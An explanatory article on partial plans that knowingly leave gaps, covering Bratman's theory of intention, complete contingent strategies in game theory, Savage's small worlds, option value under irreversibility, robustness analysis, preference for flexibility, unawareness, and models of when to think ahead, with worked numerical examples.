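# Planning with deliberate gaps: committing to a partial plan and filling it in later

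## What is a plan with deliberate gaps?

A partial plan settles some matters and knowingly leaves others for later. Most plans people make are partial. Philosophers of action study partial plans to understand what it is to intend something, and economists and decision theorists study the value of leaving a choice open. Researchers who build artificial planners have to decide how much a machine should work out before it acts.

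The standard example comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. In the morning Bratman decides to go to a concert that night. He leaves for later which concert to attend, how to get tickets, how to travel there without disrupting the day's other plans, and what to do during the intermission. He knows from the start that the plan is "importantly incomplete", and that it is all he needs for now.

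A plan's gaps are the things the planner leaves unspecified on purpose, such as the tickets. A branch is one of several courses the plan allows, which the planner can take or drop as events unfold, such as a string quartet at one hall or a piano recital at another. A completion is one way of filling every gap. If two concerts are on, tickets are on sale online and at the door, and the planner can go by bus, by taxi or on foot, then "go to a concert tonight" has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 completions (fewer if one of the halls is too far to walk to). None of them is an evening at home, because the planner decided in the morning to go to a concert. Buying a ticket online for the quartet leaves three completions.

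The philosopher Kenneth Silver points out in *Strategy (Part I)* (2020) that a partial plan need not be a piece of some larger plan, and that a person can be fully committed to it. Going to the concert is the whole plan, even though some of its features are still undecided. Silver adds that nearly every plan is partial to some degree, since even a very detailed one leaves room for invention when carrying it out.

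### The game theorist's strategy

Game theorists use the word "strategy" for the opposite extreme, a plan with no gaps. *A Course in Game Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 1994), in its chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, defines a player's strategy as a function that assigns an available action to every sequence of moves after which it is that player's turn. A plainer name for this is a complete contingent plan.

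In one of the book's examples, two people divide two objects. The first proposes a division, (2, 0), (1, 1) or (0, 2), and the second accepts or rejects it. The proposer has three strategies, one for each proposal. Only one proposal will be made, but the responder's strategy must include an answer to each of the three possible proposals, so the responder has 2³ = 8 strategies.

The definition even requires a player to specify moves that her own earlier choices rule out. In another of the book's games, the first player opens with A or B, and B ends the game. After A, the second player chooses C or D, and after C, the first player chooses E or F. A player who intends to open with B still has two distinct strategies, BE and BF, which differ only in a move she will never make. Osborne and Rubinstein concede that no one would naturally call this a plan of action. They keep the extra moves because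 the other player's reasoning can depend on them, since whether a threat is credible depends on what someone would do at a point the game may never reach.

They also define a "reduced strategy", which omits the moves that the player's own earlier choices have made irrelevant. In the game just described, this leaves three strategies instead of four. A reduced strategy has blanks only for situations the player will never reach, whereas a partial plan has blanks for situations the planner expects to reach.

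A complete contingent plan can be flexible. Someone who follows one may react to everything that happens, and an onlooker might think they were improvising, even though they made every decision beforehand.

### Conditional steps, undecided choices and unspecified steps

A conditional step, of the form "if C, do X", is not a gap in a plan, because it already settles what to do if C happens. In *Foundations of Statistics*, Leonard Savage (1972) describes a man finishing an omelet, with five good eggs in the bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. He might break the sixth into the bowl "and in case of disaster have toast". With this plan, he does not know whether he will be eating toast, but he has nothing left to decide. A complete contingent plan can consist entirely of such steps.

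Bratman's later example in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) contains real gaps. He intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday but has not yet worked out how to get from the hotel to the airport. This is an unspecified step, because he knows he needs some way to get there but has not listed the options. When he does think about it, he rules out the afternoon limousine because he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon. A cab and a bus remain, and until he picks one he has an undecided choice between two branches. A traveler who decided to take the cab if it rained and the bus otherwise would have turned that choice into a conditional step.

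An assistant who took over the omelet plan would only have to look at the egg. Choosing between the cab and the bus would take judgement, because the assistant would have to weigh speed and convenience against cost. An assistant told only to "get to the airport" would have to find the options as well.

### Why nobody writes the complete plan

Suppose a plan must cover ten successive events, each with three possible outcomes. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of outcomes. If the planner must act before each event, knowing how the earlier ones turned out, then a complete contingent plan must specify an action for 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3⁹ = 29,524 situations. The number of possible plans is the product of the number of choices in each situation, as the chapter *Theory 7* of the textbook *Game Theory Through Examples* (2014) explains. With two actions available each time, there are 2²⁹⁵²⁴ complete plans,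 a number with 8,888 digits.

A computer can easily store a table of 59,049 rows, though another ten events would bring it to about 3.5 billion. Covering every case is easy if quality does not matter. For example, "stay at home whatever happens" is a complete contingent plan. Comparing the plans and finding a good one is what becomes unmanageable. Chess shows how much harder it can be to find a good plan than to cover every case. If repetition ends the game in a draw, chess is finite, so either White can force a win, or Black can, or each side can force at least a draw. The proof works backwards from the final positions, a procedure that Osborne and Rubinstein call natural for players only when the game is fairly short.

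*Theory 7* treats the complete strategy as more a theoretical concept than a practical one, because few people prepare one before a game. It argues that theorists can still assume a player made every decision beforehand, because observers see the moves but cannot tell when the player decided on them. This assumption is harmless as long as the player would make the same decisions in advance as on the spot.

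### Two proverbs and a small world

Savage's theory still starts from a complete plan. If a rotten egg spoils the omelet, the cook has to decide what to do about breakfast, but Savage says the original list of acts should already have covered that decision. Instead of "break into bowl", it should have had several longer entries, such as one that ends in toast if the egg is rotten and another that ends in taking the family to a restaurant. If every later question is handled this way, a chain of decisions becomes a single choice of policy, made once. Savage sums up this outlook with the proverb "look before you leap", and the opposing one with "you can cross that bridge when you come to it".

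Taken to its extreme, the principle "look before you leap" requires a person to consider every possible policy for the rest of their life, in the smallest detail, and choose one now. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because the task is beyond human powers, not because the person might later regret the choice. He says that planning a picnic or playing a game of chess this way is also beyond us, even when the possibilities are narrowed as far as is reasonable.

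Savage still keeps the "look before you leap" principle, but he applies it only to simplified problems. For him, crossing a bridge when you come to it means attacking a simple problem by confining attention to a "small world" in which you can look before you leap. Jones, for instance, can buy a sedan or a convertible for a thousand dollars, or buy no car. In the small world, each choice has a certain outcome. In the "grand world" none does, because the convertible is worth choosing only if Jones gets a long vacation somewhere warm, and any car is a mistake if illness in the family causes a financial emergency. Each state of the small world groups together many states of the grand one, and each small-world consequence is itself an act with uncertain results. "Own the convertible" therefore leaves gaps, because Jones has yet to decide how to use the car. Savage granted that a prize is more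 accurately an opportunity to choose among further acts, and he let the best of those acts represent the whole set.

A badly chosen small world can mislead even a consistent person. Suppose Jones thinks the summer is equally likely to be warm or cold, and a convertible is worth three units to him in a warm summer and one unit in a cold one. He considers bets on the weather with the convertible as the prize. Anyone who treats the car's value as fixed and infers Jones's probabilities from those bets will get, by Savage's formula, (3 × ½) / (3 × ½ + 1 × ½), or 75 percent for a warm summer. Savage thought people were unlikely to make this mistake, but he could find no practical test for it. He also had no general rule for choosing small worlds and left the choice to judgement and experience.

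In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) reads these pages as a limit on Savage's whole theory. He takes the axioms to apply only after the decision-maker has considered all the information that might ever arrive, worked out what she would then believe, and revised her gut feelings until everything fits together. Binmore's earlier paper *Making decisions in large worlds* describes a small world as one where it is always feasible to look before you leap, and a large world as one where you cannot cross some bridges before you come to them.

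Savage uses "small world" slightly differently. For him, it is something a person carves out of a bigger problem, while Binmore tends to speak of situations that simply are small or large. They also classify games differently. Binmore counts a game as a small world almost by definition, whereas Savage uses chess as an example of something nobody can plan. Both have a point, because a plan can be incomplete for two reasons. In chess, the rules determine every position that could arise, but there are too many to go through. In finance or science, nobody can even list the possibilities.

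Savage doubted that any single saying could capture what is true in both proverbs. His son Sam Savage attempted one in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020): the more options you have in place for crossing bridges, the less you need to look before you leap.

### Strategy in the ordinary sense

Generals and managers use "strategy" for something much looser than a function on histories. Silver proposes that a strategy is the content of a partial plan, a representation of a pattern of actions that might secure some end. "Plan" can refer to such a representation or to the state of mind of the person who holds it. "Strategy" refers only to the representation, so there can be strategies that nobody has thought of. Some plans contain no strategy. Silver's plan for Sunday is to get up whenever, have brunch with friends and perhaps write something, and it would be odd to call that a strategy. The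 word applies when a goal seems achievable but the agent risks failing.

How partial a strategy should be depends partly on how well people can carry it out. Silver separates the chance that a strategy succeeds if people follow it from the chance that they manage to follow it. Suppose a detailed strategy has a 90 percent chance of succeeding if followed, but the team has only a 50 percent chance of following it. For a looser strategy, the chances are 70 percent and 90 percent. If any lapse in execution means failure, the detailed strategy has a 45 percent chance of success and the looser one 63 percent. Silver warns against relying only on the product of the two chances, since small slips ruin some strategies and hardly affect others.

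Leaving details out of a plan saves thinking time and gives people room to adjust. The philosopher Justin Snedegar, whom Silver quotes, adds that very specific plans are more likely to need abandoning when new information arrives, and are harder to fit with other people's plans. But a strategy that leaves out too much is too sketchy to act on. Silver concludes that a strategy must be specific enough to guide conduct and general enough for the people involved to understand and follow. Silver admits that this answer is generic. An expert chess player can use a technical strategy that would baffle a beginner, while a manager needs one that staff with different training can keep referring to.

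### Gaps, oversights and having no plan

A deliberate gap looks the same as an oversight in a written plan. A traveler's notes may leave out the trip to the airport because the traveler plans to decide on Sunday how to get there, or because the traveler never thought about it. A traveler who knows about the gap can keep an hour free, carry some cash and return to the question in time, but one who overlooked the trip has no prompt to do so. According to Bratman, rationality requires planners to fill in the means at least as far as they believe the plan now needs.

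Some oversights are nobody's fault. Binmore's examples include the credit crunch of 2007–2008 and Isaac Newton's failure to consider that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add up. Such a surprise can prompt people to revise their judgement of which events are likelier. That kind of revision would be irrational in a small world, where the person has examined everything beforehand, but Binmore argues that in a large world it would be foolish not to think again. A planner can still allow for surprises in general by holding back some time or money. This reserve counts as a deliberate gap, although the planner cannot say what will fill it.

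A plan with gaps is different from having no plan. Bratman's intention to fly on Sunday is unfinished, but it already rules out anything that would keep him in town, and it raises the question of how to get to the airport. On his account, someone with such an intention also tends not to reconsider it. Someone who waits until Sunday to decide what to do has ruled nothing out and has no such question to answer.

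People can arrive at a strategy without starting from a plan. Silver discusses these "emergent" strategies, which management researchers have traced in companies and which also occur in games. A chess player may notice at move twenty that all her moves so far have put pressure on the same side of the board, and decide to attack there. She has a partial plan only from that decision on, because her earlier moves formed a pattern she hadn't planned.

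## What is it worth to keep options open?

The value of flexibility is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of choosing now. Let u(a) be the payoff of option a, which depends on facts the planner does not know yet, and let the "signal" be whatever she will learn before she has to choose. Then

value of flexibility = E[ maxₐ E(u(a) | signal) ] − maxₐ E(u(a)),

where E is an average weighted by probability. In the first term, the planner sees the signal and then takes the option that looks best in the light of it. In the second, she takes the option that looks best today and stays with it.

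Suppose the world is in one of two equally likely states. Option A is worth 10 in the first state and nothing in the second, while option B is worth 4 in the first and 8 in the second. On average A is worth 5 and B is worth 6, so a planner who must choose now takes B. If she can wait until she knows the state, she takes A in the first and B in the second, and averages (10 + 8) / 2 = 9.

Suppose she gets only a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. When it predicts the first state, A is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 and B is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 = 4.8, so she takes A. When it predicts the second, A is worth 2 and B is worth 7.2, so she takes B. The two forecasts are equally likely, so she gets 7.6 on average.

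| What she learns before choosing | Expected payoff | Value of keeping both options open |
|---|---|---|
| The true state | 9 | 3 |
| A forecast that is right 80% of the time | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| Nothing useful | 6 | 0 |

The top figure, 3, is the "expected value of perfect information", which *Robustness & Deep Uncertainty* (Doss-Gollin, 2026) defines by the same subtraction. Any cost of keeping both options open reduces these figures. A deposit of 2 to hold both is worth paying if you will learn the full truth before choosing, but not if you will get only the forecast.

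A forecast that is better than a coin toss is still worth nothing if it never changes the planner's choice. At 55 percent accuracy, a forecast of the first state raises A's expected payoff to 5.5 and lowers B's to 5.8, so she takes B whichever state is forecast. The forecast has value only when its accuracy exceeds 4/7, or about 57 percent.

### Why the value cannot be negative

Whatever the signal, the planner can still take B, the option she would have chosen today. She switches only if the signal makes another option look better, so on average she cannot lose by waiting. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the formal reason, Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the expected maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the expectations.

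This holds only on average. The 80 percent forecast is wrong one time in five, and a planner who takes A on a wrong forecast gets nothing when B would have given her 8. She also has to know how reliable the forecast is. If she follows the 55 percent forecast as though it were certain, she expects 5.85, less than the 6 she could get by ignoring it.

The argument also assumes that the information is free and that the planner will judge the options later by the standards she holds now. Someone who expects to give in to temptation, for example, may prefer fewer options.

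### Decisions that cannot be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, applied this reasoning to decisions that permanently destroy something. For example, a landowner who preserves a piece of land now can still choose to develop it later, but developing it now removes that choice.

*The precautionary principle when project implementation capacity is congestible* (Heyes and Kapur, 2023) sets out a two-period version of the problem. As an illustration, suppose developing a piece of land brings 10 in the first period and 50 in the second, but destroys a natural resource. The resource has a 0.4 probability of being worth 100 and is otherwise worth nothing, and the owner will find out which before the second period. Developing now brings 60, while preserving the land for good brings 40 on average, so the owner would develop if she had to decide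 today. If she waits, she can keep the resource if it is valuable and develop the land if it is not, which brings 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 on average.

With these numbers, Heyes and Kapur's formulas imply that an owner who must decide now should develop if the chance of a valuable resource is at most 60 percent, while an owner who can wait should develop now only if it is at most 20 percent. Between these thresholds, a project that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test is still worth postponing, and Heyes and Kapur identify this range with the precautionary principle.

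By the definition at the start of this section, the owner's flexibility is worth 70 − 60 = 10. Environmental economists usually report a different number, which they call option value or quasi-option value. They compare waiting and learning with waiting and learning nothing. An owner who waited and learned nothing would expect 50 from developing in the second period, so the option value is 70 − 50 = 20. Half of that offsets the first-period income she gives up by waiting.

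Fisher argues that this option value equals the one in Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of investment, where a firm's chance to build a factory resembles a call option on a share. His proof subtracts one maximum from another and cancels the terms they share, which works only if waiting is the better first move even without learning. In this example it is not, and Dixit and Pindyck's measure gives 10 where Fisher's gives 20. Waiting is better by either measure, but anyone who quotes an option value should specify which measure they used. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) had already shown that option value is distinct from the value of information in the decision as a whole. It also found that some of the standard conclusions change when the owner can develop part of the land.

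According to the OECD's account of quasi-option value, waiting is worthwhile only if there is an opportunity to learn, as well as uncertainty and irreversibility. Fisher stresses that learning and postponement depend on each other, because an owner gains nothing by postponing without learning and cannot use new information after building.

Irreversibility can also count against caution. Heyes and Kapur cite work by Ben Bernanke and by Pindyck on spending to prevent environmental damage. What that money buys may have no other use if a pollutant turns out to be less harmful than people feared. Sometimes both courses close off later options, and the planner has to compare which options she would lose with each.

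Heyes and Kapur add a drawback of waiting that models with a single project leave out. An organization that can carry out only so much at once may never get back to a postponed project, or may get back to it by delaying a newer one. This gives a planner a reason to decide early, which they call "keeping the desk clear". The reason is stronger when she expects important projects to arrive, and weaker when she expects those projects to benefit from waiting too.

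### Counting the good outcomes still within reach

All these calculations need probabilities and payoffs. The operational researcher Jonathan Rosenhead developed a measure for planners who have neither. *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions* presents the idea for companies that expand through a series of investments over many years. The scheme that looks best today may look poor before it is finished, so the early steps should keep open as many good schemes as possible.

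Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the robustness of a first commitment as the fraction of acceptable end options that it keeps open. Suppose a company identifies eight warehouse networks that would be acceptable in ten years. Six include a warehouse in Leeds and three include one in Bristol. Building first in Leeds scores 6/8, or 0.75, and building first in Bristol scores 3/8, or 0.375, even if the network that looks best today includes Bristol.

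The Institute for Manufacturing's *Robustness Analysis* describes the method as a way to exploit the difference between decisions and plans. The company has a partial plan because it has decided on one warehouse, while the rest of the network is still only planned. The score measures how many good ways to complete the plan remain after that first step.

The score ignores how good each acceptable option is and how similar the options are. Suppose one commitment leaves open five schemes that all depend on rising demand, while another leaves open one scheme for rising demand and one for falling demand. If these are all the acceptable schemes, the first commitment scores 5/7 and the second 2/7, although only the second offers any protection against a fall. Rosenhead's method also lets a planner calculate a separate score for each possible future. The first commitment then scores 5/6 if demand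 rises and 0 if it falls, while the second scores 1/6 if demand rises and 1 if it falls. To choose between them, the planner still has to judge how much each future matters. *A rigorous definition of Robustness Analysis* (Wong and Rosenhead, 2000) later revised the method and added new scores.

### Not knowing what you will want

A planner may know all the facts and still be unsure what she will feel like doing. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who first choose a menu (a set of options) and later pick one item from it. A concertgoer might compare a ticket for a string quartet, a ticket for a piano recital, and a ticket that admits her to either. If she knows which concert she will prefer, the flexible ticket is worth only as much to her as the better of the other two. Kreps asked how to interpret the preferences of someone who values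 it more than both.

He assumed a finite set of items and a complete, consistent ranking of the menus, and imposed two further conditions. A menu must be at least as good as any smaller menu contained in it. And if adding certain items to a menu brings no gain, adding them to a larger menu that contains the first must bring none either. Kreps proved that a ranking meets these conditions exactly when there is a list of "subjective states" s, and a utility U(z, s) for each item z in each state, such that the person ranks every menu x by

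Σₛ max U(z, s), taking the best item z in x for each state s.

She therefore chooses among menus as if she expected to learn her mood and then pick the item that suits it. Suppose there are two moods. The quartet has utility 5 in the first and 0 in the second, and the recital has 2 in the first and 4 in the second. The quartet ticket is then worth 5, the recital ticket 2 + 4 = 6, and the flexible ticket 5 + 4 = 9. These are the totals from options A and B, which already include the probability of one half.

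Nobody can recover that probability from her choices. The totals stay the same if the first mood has a probability of one quarter and its utilities are doubled, with a matching adjustment to the second. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, notes that representations like Kreps's cannot separate a person's tastes from her beliefs about them, and proposes eliciting the beliefs by letting her choice of menu depend on outside information. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, use a richer set of menus to show that the list of possible future preferences is essentially unique. Their version also covers people who would sometimes rather have fewer options.

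A person can meet all of Kreps's conditions, and so choose as if they were uncertain, without being uncertain. For example, someone who likes long menus and ranks them by the number of items meets the conditions. The theorem represents this person with one state for each item, and in that state only that item has any value.

Rosenhead's score has the same form. It equals the expected payoff of a planner who thinks that exactly one of the acceptable end options will be useful, and that each is equally likely to be the one. This lends some support to a worry that Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise in *Tough enough?* about robustness measures in general. Planners use such measures because they feel unable to assign probabilities, yet the measures may implicitly assume a probability distribution. Mogensen and Thorstad think the worry may have an answer.

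### Contingencies nobody can name

A person need not be able to describe the subjective states in Kreps's model. She may want more options only because something she hasn't thought of could come up. Dekel and colleagues report that Kreps reinterpreted his theorem in 1992 as a model of unforeseen contingencies. Nehring (1999) likewise treats uncertainty about future preferences as reflecting contingencies that people expect to arise but cannot specify in advance.

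Piermont's *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice* (2017) proves that every ranking that satisfies Kreps's conditions could belong to someone who is aware of every option and merely unsure which one she will prefer, so a taste for flexibility is not evidence of unawareness. To detect unawareness, Piermont looks at whether people will accept a contingent plan.

His example is Hal, who will buy a phone in six months and must tell his mother Avril today which one to get. If Hal knows the three phones on offer but not their prices, he can leave her complete instructions for which phone to buy at any set of prices. If he has never heard of the third phone, he cannot include it in the instructions. He sees no reason to wait if he doesn't suspect that he is missing any phones, but if he suspects there may be phones he has never heard of, he would rather wait than leave any list of instructions.

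Piermont calls a contingent plan acceptable if the person knows today that it will never assign her something unavailable, or something she will by then know to be worse than another option. He proves two theorems for a finite number of possible states. A fully aware person always has an acceptable plan, because she can go through everything she might learn and name the best option in each case. And if a person finds every plan unacceptable, she knows she may be unaware of something.

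A researcher could observe this without mentioning an unfamiliar product, since mentioning one would spoil the test. Hal writes his own plan and states the smallest payment he would accept to commit to it. The researcher then draws a sum at random. If the sum is at least as large as Hal's figure, he receives it and must follow the plan. Otherwise, he chooses in six months. Hal gains nothing by misstating his figure, and if he were fully aware, he would ask for zero.

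The second theorem establishes only that a person who refuses every plan knows something may be missing from her picture, not that she knows something is missing. In one of Piermont's examples, the agent is aware of everything that exists and still rejects every plan, because she cannot rule out a better option that she has never heard of.

Even the weaker conclusion depends on the conditions of the test. Piermont notes that a fully aware person might refuse to commit if no court could verify the events her plan depends on. His agents also reason perfectly and write plans without effort. A real person asked to plan for 29,524 situations might decline because of the work, even if she could name them all.

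Hal's plans also have to name an item for each condition. He could tell Avril to buy whichever phone has the best reviews in six months, and this rule could pick out a phone he has never heard of, but it would still leave him worse off than waiting if his tastes differ from the reviewers'. A partial plan is another way to avoid the problem, because Hal commits to buying a phone and leaves the model open.

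### A contract with a blank in it

Piermont also gives a case in which two parties do better with a gap in their agreement than with a complete one. A principal offers an agent a contract that specifies an action for each of two equally likely states. The agent knows of actions x and y, and thinks she could get 3 in the first state and 4 in the second by declining. If the contract mentions an action she has never heard of, she concludes that she has underestimated her alternatives and raises her demands to 6 and 5.

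The principal's best complete contract specifies action x in the first state, and action y plus a payment of 1 in the second. The agent gets 3 in the first state and 4 in the second, and the principal averages 3. Using a third action, z, in the second state would give the agent 3 and 5 and the principal 4 in both states, with no payment. But once the principal names z, the agent holds out for more, and the principal can average only 2.5. So he doesn't mention z, although it would benefit them both.

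If the contract specifies x for the first state and leaves the second open, the agent accepts. When the second state comes, the principal proposes z, which gives the agent the 5 she now demands. Piermont admits he has left out the possibility that an agent who sees a blank in a contract will wonder why it is there and raise her demands anyway.

### Choosing when the picture may be incomplete

Theorists had trouble even describing such an agent. In 1998 Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini showed that in standard models, where a person's knowledge consists of ruling out some states of the world, reasonable-looking axioms force her to be aware of everything or of nothing. Piermont avoids this result by separating what a person would know if she were aware of everything from what she can actually use. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) shows that slightly weakening one of the axioms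 also avoids it.

Philosophers disagree about how much unawareness changes the theory of rational choice. Mogensen and Thorstad cite Richard Bradley's argument that unawareness requires only trivial revisions to the Bayesian rules for what to believe at any one time. Piermont holds that no amount of ordinary uncertainty can reproduce the behavior he describes. The two views are compatible because Piermont's results concern the choice between committing now and deciding later.

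Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, propose a way for such an agent to compare actions. She gives each action a probability ξ of producing a surprise that her current picture cannot explain, and puts a single value v* on being surprised. For a choice made only once, an action is then worth

ξ · v* + (1 − ξ) · (its expected payoff according to her current picture).

In one example, a colonial governor in India paid a bounty for dead cobras. Local people bred cobras to collect it, many escaped, and the snake population grew. The paper supposes that the governor expected a value of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but ended up with −5. He gave no weight to surprises. If he had set v* at −5 and thought the chance of a surprise was above one in four, the formula would have favored not offering the bounty.

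Surprises can also be good, in which case v* gives the agent a reason to explore. Halpern and colleagues conclude that she explores only when the options she understands have low value. How low depends on v*. For example, an unfamiliar action might be worth 4 by her current understanding, with a 20 percent chance of a surprise. If v* is 10, the action is worth 5.2 overall, so she chooses a familiar one worth 6. If v* is 20, it is worth 7.2, so she tries it. Halpern and colleagues treat v* as the agent's best guess and offer no method for estimating it.

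A group can sometimes become aware of more possibilities before it chooses, since one member may have thought of something the others have not. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) looks for procedures that reach the choice with the greatest total benefit, given everything that any member is aware of. It has a mediator collect first reports, tell everyone the combined list of possibilities, and let them respond to it, because a single round of reports is not enough. The list will still omit any possibility that no member has thought of.

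## When does it pay to think later instead of now?

A planner choosing between options A and B can gain 1.6 by waiting for a forecast that is right 80 percent of the time. But she can gain the same 1.6 without leaving anything open, by writing down today "A if the forecast is for the first state, B if it is for the second" and following that plan later. The economist Ariel Rubinstein made the general point in 1998 that a fully rational person who expects news does equally well whether she decides now how to respond to each possible item or waits for the news and then decides. Her expected payoff is a sum with one term for each possible item of news, and picking the best action for each term gives the same total before or after the news arrives.

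The value of flexibility is therefore a reason to let actions depend on events, but it doesn't explain why a plan would have gaps, because a complete contingent plan already lets actions depend on events. One explanation for gaps is unawareness, as with Hal and the phone he had never heard of. A more ordinary one is that thinking takes time and effort, and someone who waits has to think only about the news that arrives instead of all the news that could have arrived.

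### An investor who needs time to think

In *Thinking Ahead*, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005) built a model in which the only downside of thinking is delay. Their propositions come from a working paper. The journal version, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2009), presents the same model, in which thought experiments take time.

Suppose an investor can pay I to open a restaurant. One period later she learns whether her customers are mostly office workers or mostly families, which are equally likely. In either situation she can offer a standard menu (the safe action), which returns S = 6, or an unusual menu (the risky action), which returns either H = 10 or nothing. She thinks the unusual menu has a v = 0.7 chance of returning H in each situation. Learning whether it would succeed with one kind of customer wouldn't help her predict whether it would succeed with the other. Money that arrives one period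 later is worth d = 0.9 times as much.

She can find the better menu by thinking. Each period of thought about one situation has a chance L = 0.5 of settling the question, and otherwise leaves her where she was. If the answer comes in the first period, she can act on it at once. If not, time moves on and she tries again. On average, the delay multiplies the value of whatever is waiting for the answer by

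M = L / (1 − (1 − L)d) = 0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 0.909.

Each question therefore reduces the value of whatever has to wait for its answer by about 9 percent. If she always knows the better menu, she earns P = v × H + (1 − v) × S = 8.8 on average. If she never thinks, her best guess is the unusual menu, which averages 7.

Bolton and Faure-Grimaud assume that the investment is worth making even if she always plays safe, which here means that I is below 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. Nothing she could discover would change her mind about investing, so waiting has no option value. They find that she may still have a reason to think before she invests, because there is a gap between paying for the restaurant and earning from it. Thinking beforehand lets her act as soon as the customers appear.

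### Three ways to schedule the thinking

Suppose the restaurant costs 3.5. With every answer already in hand, the project would be worth 0.9 × 8.8 − 3.5 = 4.42.

If she invests at once and thinks on the spot, she only has to answer one question, about the customers who actually come. But she has already paid, so the whole return of 7.92 is delayed while she works out the answer. She loses 9 percent of it, or 0.72, and expects 3.70.

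With complete planning, she answers both questions before investing. This postpones her payment as well as her return, so each delay reduces only the net value of 4.42. But there are two delays, and one of the answers will turn out to be useless. Together, the delays reduce the net value by about 17 percent, or 0.77, leaving an expected 3.65.

The third way is to go step by step, thinking about the office workers first and then deciding whether to go on to the families. If the families come, she will have to think about them anyway, and their money will arrive equally late whether she does it now or later. Thinking about them now only delays the money she would earn from the office workers and the payment of I. So she should stop and invest if the office workers' share of the return covers the whole investment. If the unusual menu suits them, that share is 0.9 × 10 / 2 = 4.5, which is more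 than 3.5, and she invests. If it doesn't, the share is 0.9 × 6 / 2 = 2.7, and she keeps thinking. This schedule is worth 3.71.

| Schedule | I = 2 | I = 3.5 | I = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never think, offer the unusual menu | 4.30 | 2.80 | 1.30 |
| Think on the spot | 5.20 | 3.70 | 2.20 |
| Step by step, stopping at good news | 5.04 | 3.71 | 2.38 |
| Complete planning | 4.89 | 3.65 | 2.41 |

Setting the payoffs equal gives the general rule. Thinking on the spot is best when

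I ≤ M × d × (P − v × H/2) / (1 + M − v × M),

which is 3.41 here. Complete planning is best when I ≥ d × H/2, or 4.5, because then even good news about one kind of customer does not cover the investment. Between the two thresholds she should go step by step. An expensive project has a small net value, so delaying it costs little, and paying early and then waiting for the return costs a lot.

The step-by-step investor now has a partial plan. She has committed her money and knows what to do if office workers come, but has knowingly left the other case open. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud see this as a foundation for "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for taking the first option that is good enough. Critics had complained that Simon's theory simply assumes a standard for "good enough", but here the standard follows from the costs of delay.

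The table also shows that the schedule matters little in this example. At I = 3.5, the best and worst of the three ways to think differ by 0.06, while never thinking loses 0.91.

### Quick thinkers, slow thinkers and impatient ones

If a period of thought settles the question with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, the first threshold rises from 3.41 to 3.64. An investor facing a cost of 3.5 should now leave all her thinking for later. Quicker thinkers leave more open because they can work out what to offer customers soon after they arrive, so preparation saves them little. But the advantage is tiny, with thinking on the spot yielding 4.333 and going step by step yielding 4.331.

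The speed of thinking also has a limited effect on the rule. As L approaches 1, the first threshold approaches 3.67 and the second stays at 4.5. All three schedules give the same value, 4.42, only when L is exactly 1 and thinking takes no time, as in Rubinstein's case.

The formulas apply to people quick enough for thinking on the spot to be worthwhile, which in this example means an L of at least 0.28. Slower people do better to guess if they arrive unprepared, but they may still gain by thinking in advance. With L = 0.2 and I = 5, answering both questions before investing is worth 1.49, guessing is worth 1.30, and thinking on the spot is worth 0.66.

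Bolton and Faure-Grimaud find, counterintuitively, that someone who discounts the future heavily plans more, up to the point where thinking stops being worthwhile at all. An impatient investor dislikes having her money tied up in a restaurant while she works out the menu. If d falls to 0.8, the thresholds drop to 2.83 and 4.0.

### Which questions to think about first

It pays to think about likely situations first. Suppose office workers have a 70 percent chance of being the main customers, with I still at 3.5. If the investor thinks only about them and then opens, she expects 3.82, more than the 3.70 from thinking on the spot. If she starts with the families, she can expect at most 3.65, because no answer about such an unlikely case is good enough for her to stop thinking there.

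This example also shows that another result in the paper depends on all situations being equally likely. When they are, thinking ahead about one of them is never worthwhile if you would invest whatever the answer turned out to be. Here the chance of office workers is 70 percent, and thinking ahead about them is worthwhile even though she invests whatever she learns.

It is better to think about easy questions before hard ones. Suppose the chances are equal again, and a period of thought settles the office workers' menu with probability 0.9 and the families' with probability 0.3. Starting with the easy question is worth 3.68, starting with the hard one 3.55, and leaving both for later 3.63. The order makes no difference if she answers both questions before she invests, but it matters when the first answer is good enough to stop on, because she may then never have to answer the hard question.

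Situations with more at stake also deserve earlier thought, since a good answer there is more likely to justify going ahead. Urgent situations do too. If the office workers needed a menu on opening day and the families only a month later, the investor could use that month to think about the families. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud connect these priorities with Roy Radner and Michael Rothschild's "putting out fires", where a manager always attends to the worst current problem. They argue that the same ordering makes sense even for people who aren't under that kind of pressure.

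An investor who believes that the two situations are alike can save more time by answering one question and using the answer for both. If they seem similar enough, she won't check the second case when it arises. She reacts faster but makes more mistakes, and Bolton and Faure-Grimaud remark that she would look overconfident to an observer. An error that looks careless can therefore come from a sensible decision to spend less time thinking.

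### When there are too many futures

With N equally likely situations, the investor who thinks on the spot still has only one question to answer, and she still expects 3.70 at a cost of 3.5. Complete planning takes N rounds of thought, and each prepared answer has only a one-in-N chance of being used. For ten situations, the value of complete planning falls to 1.70, less than she would get by guessing.

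Bolton and Faure-Grimaud prove that she should invest immediately and do no thinking ahead whenever

N ≥ dS / (dS − I).

At a cost of 3.5, this already holds with three situations, and at a cost of 5 it holds with fourteen or more. The condition is sufficient, so she may still do best to leave all the thinking for later when there are fewer situations. The same reasoning applies more strongly to the ten successive events with three outcomes each, because a complete contingent plan has to cover 29,524 situations and a person will meet only ten of them.

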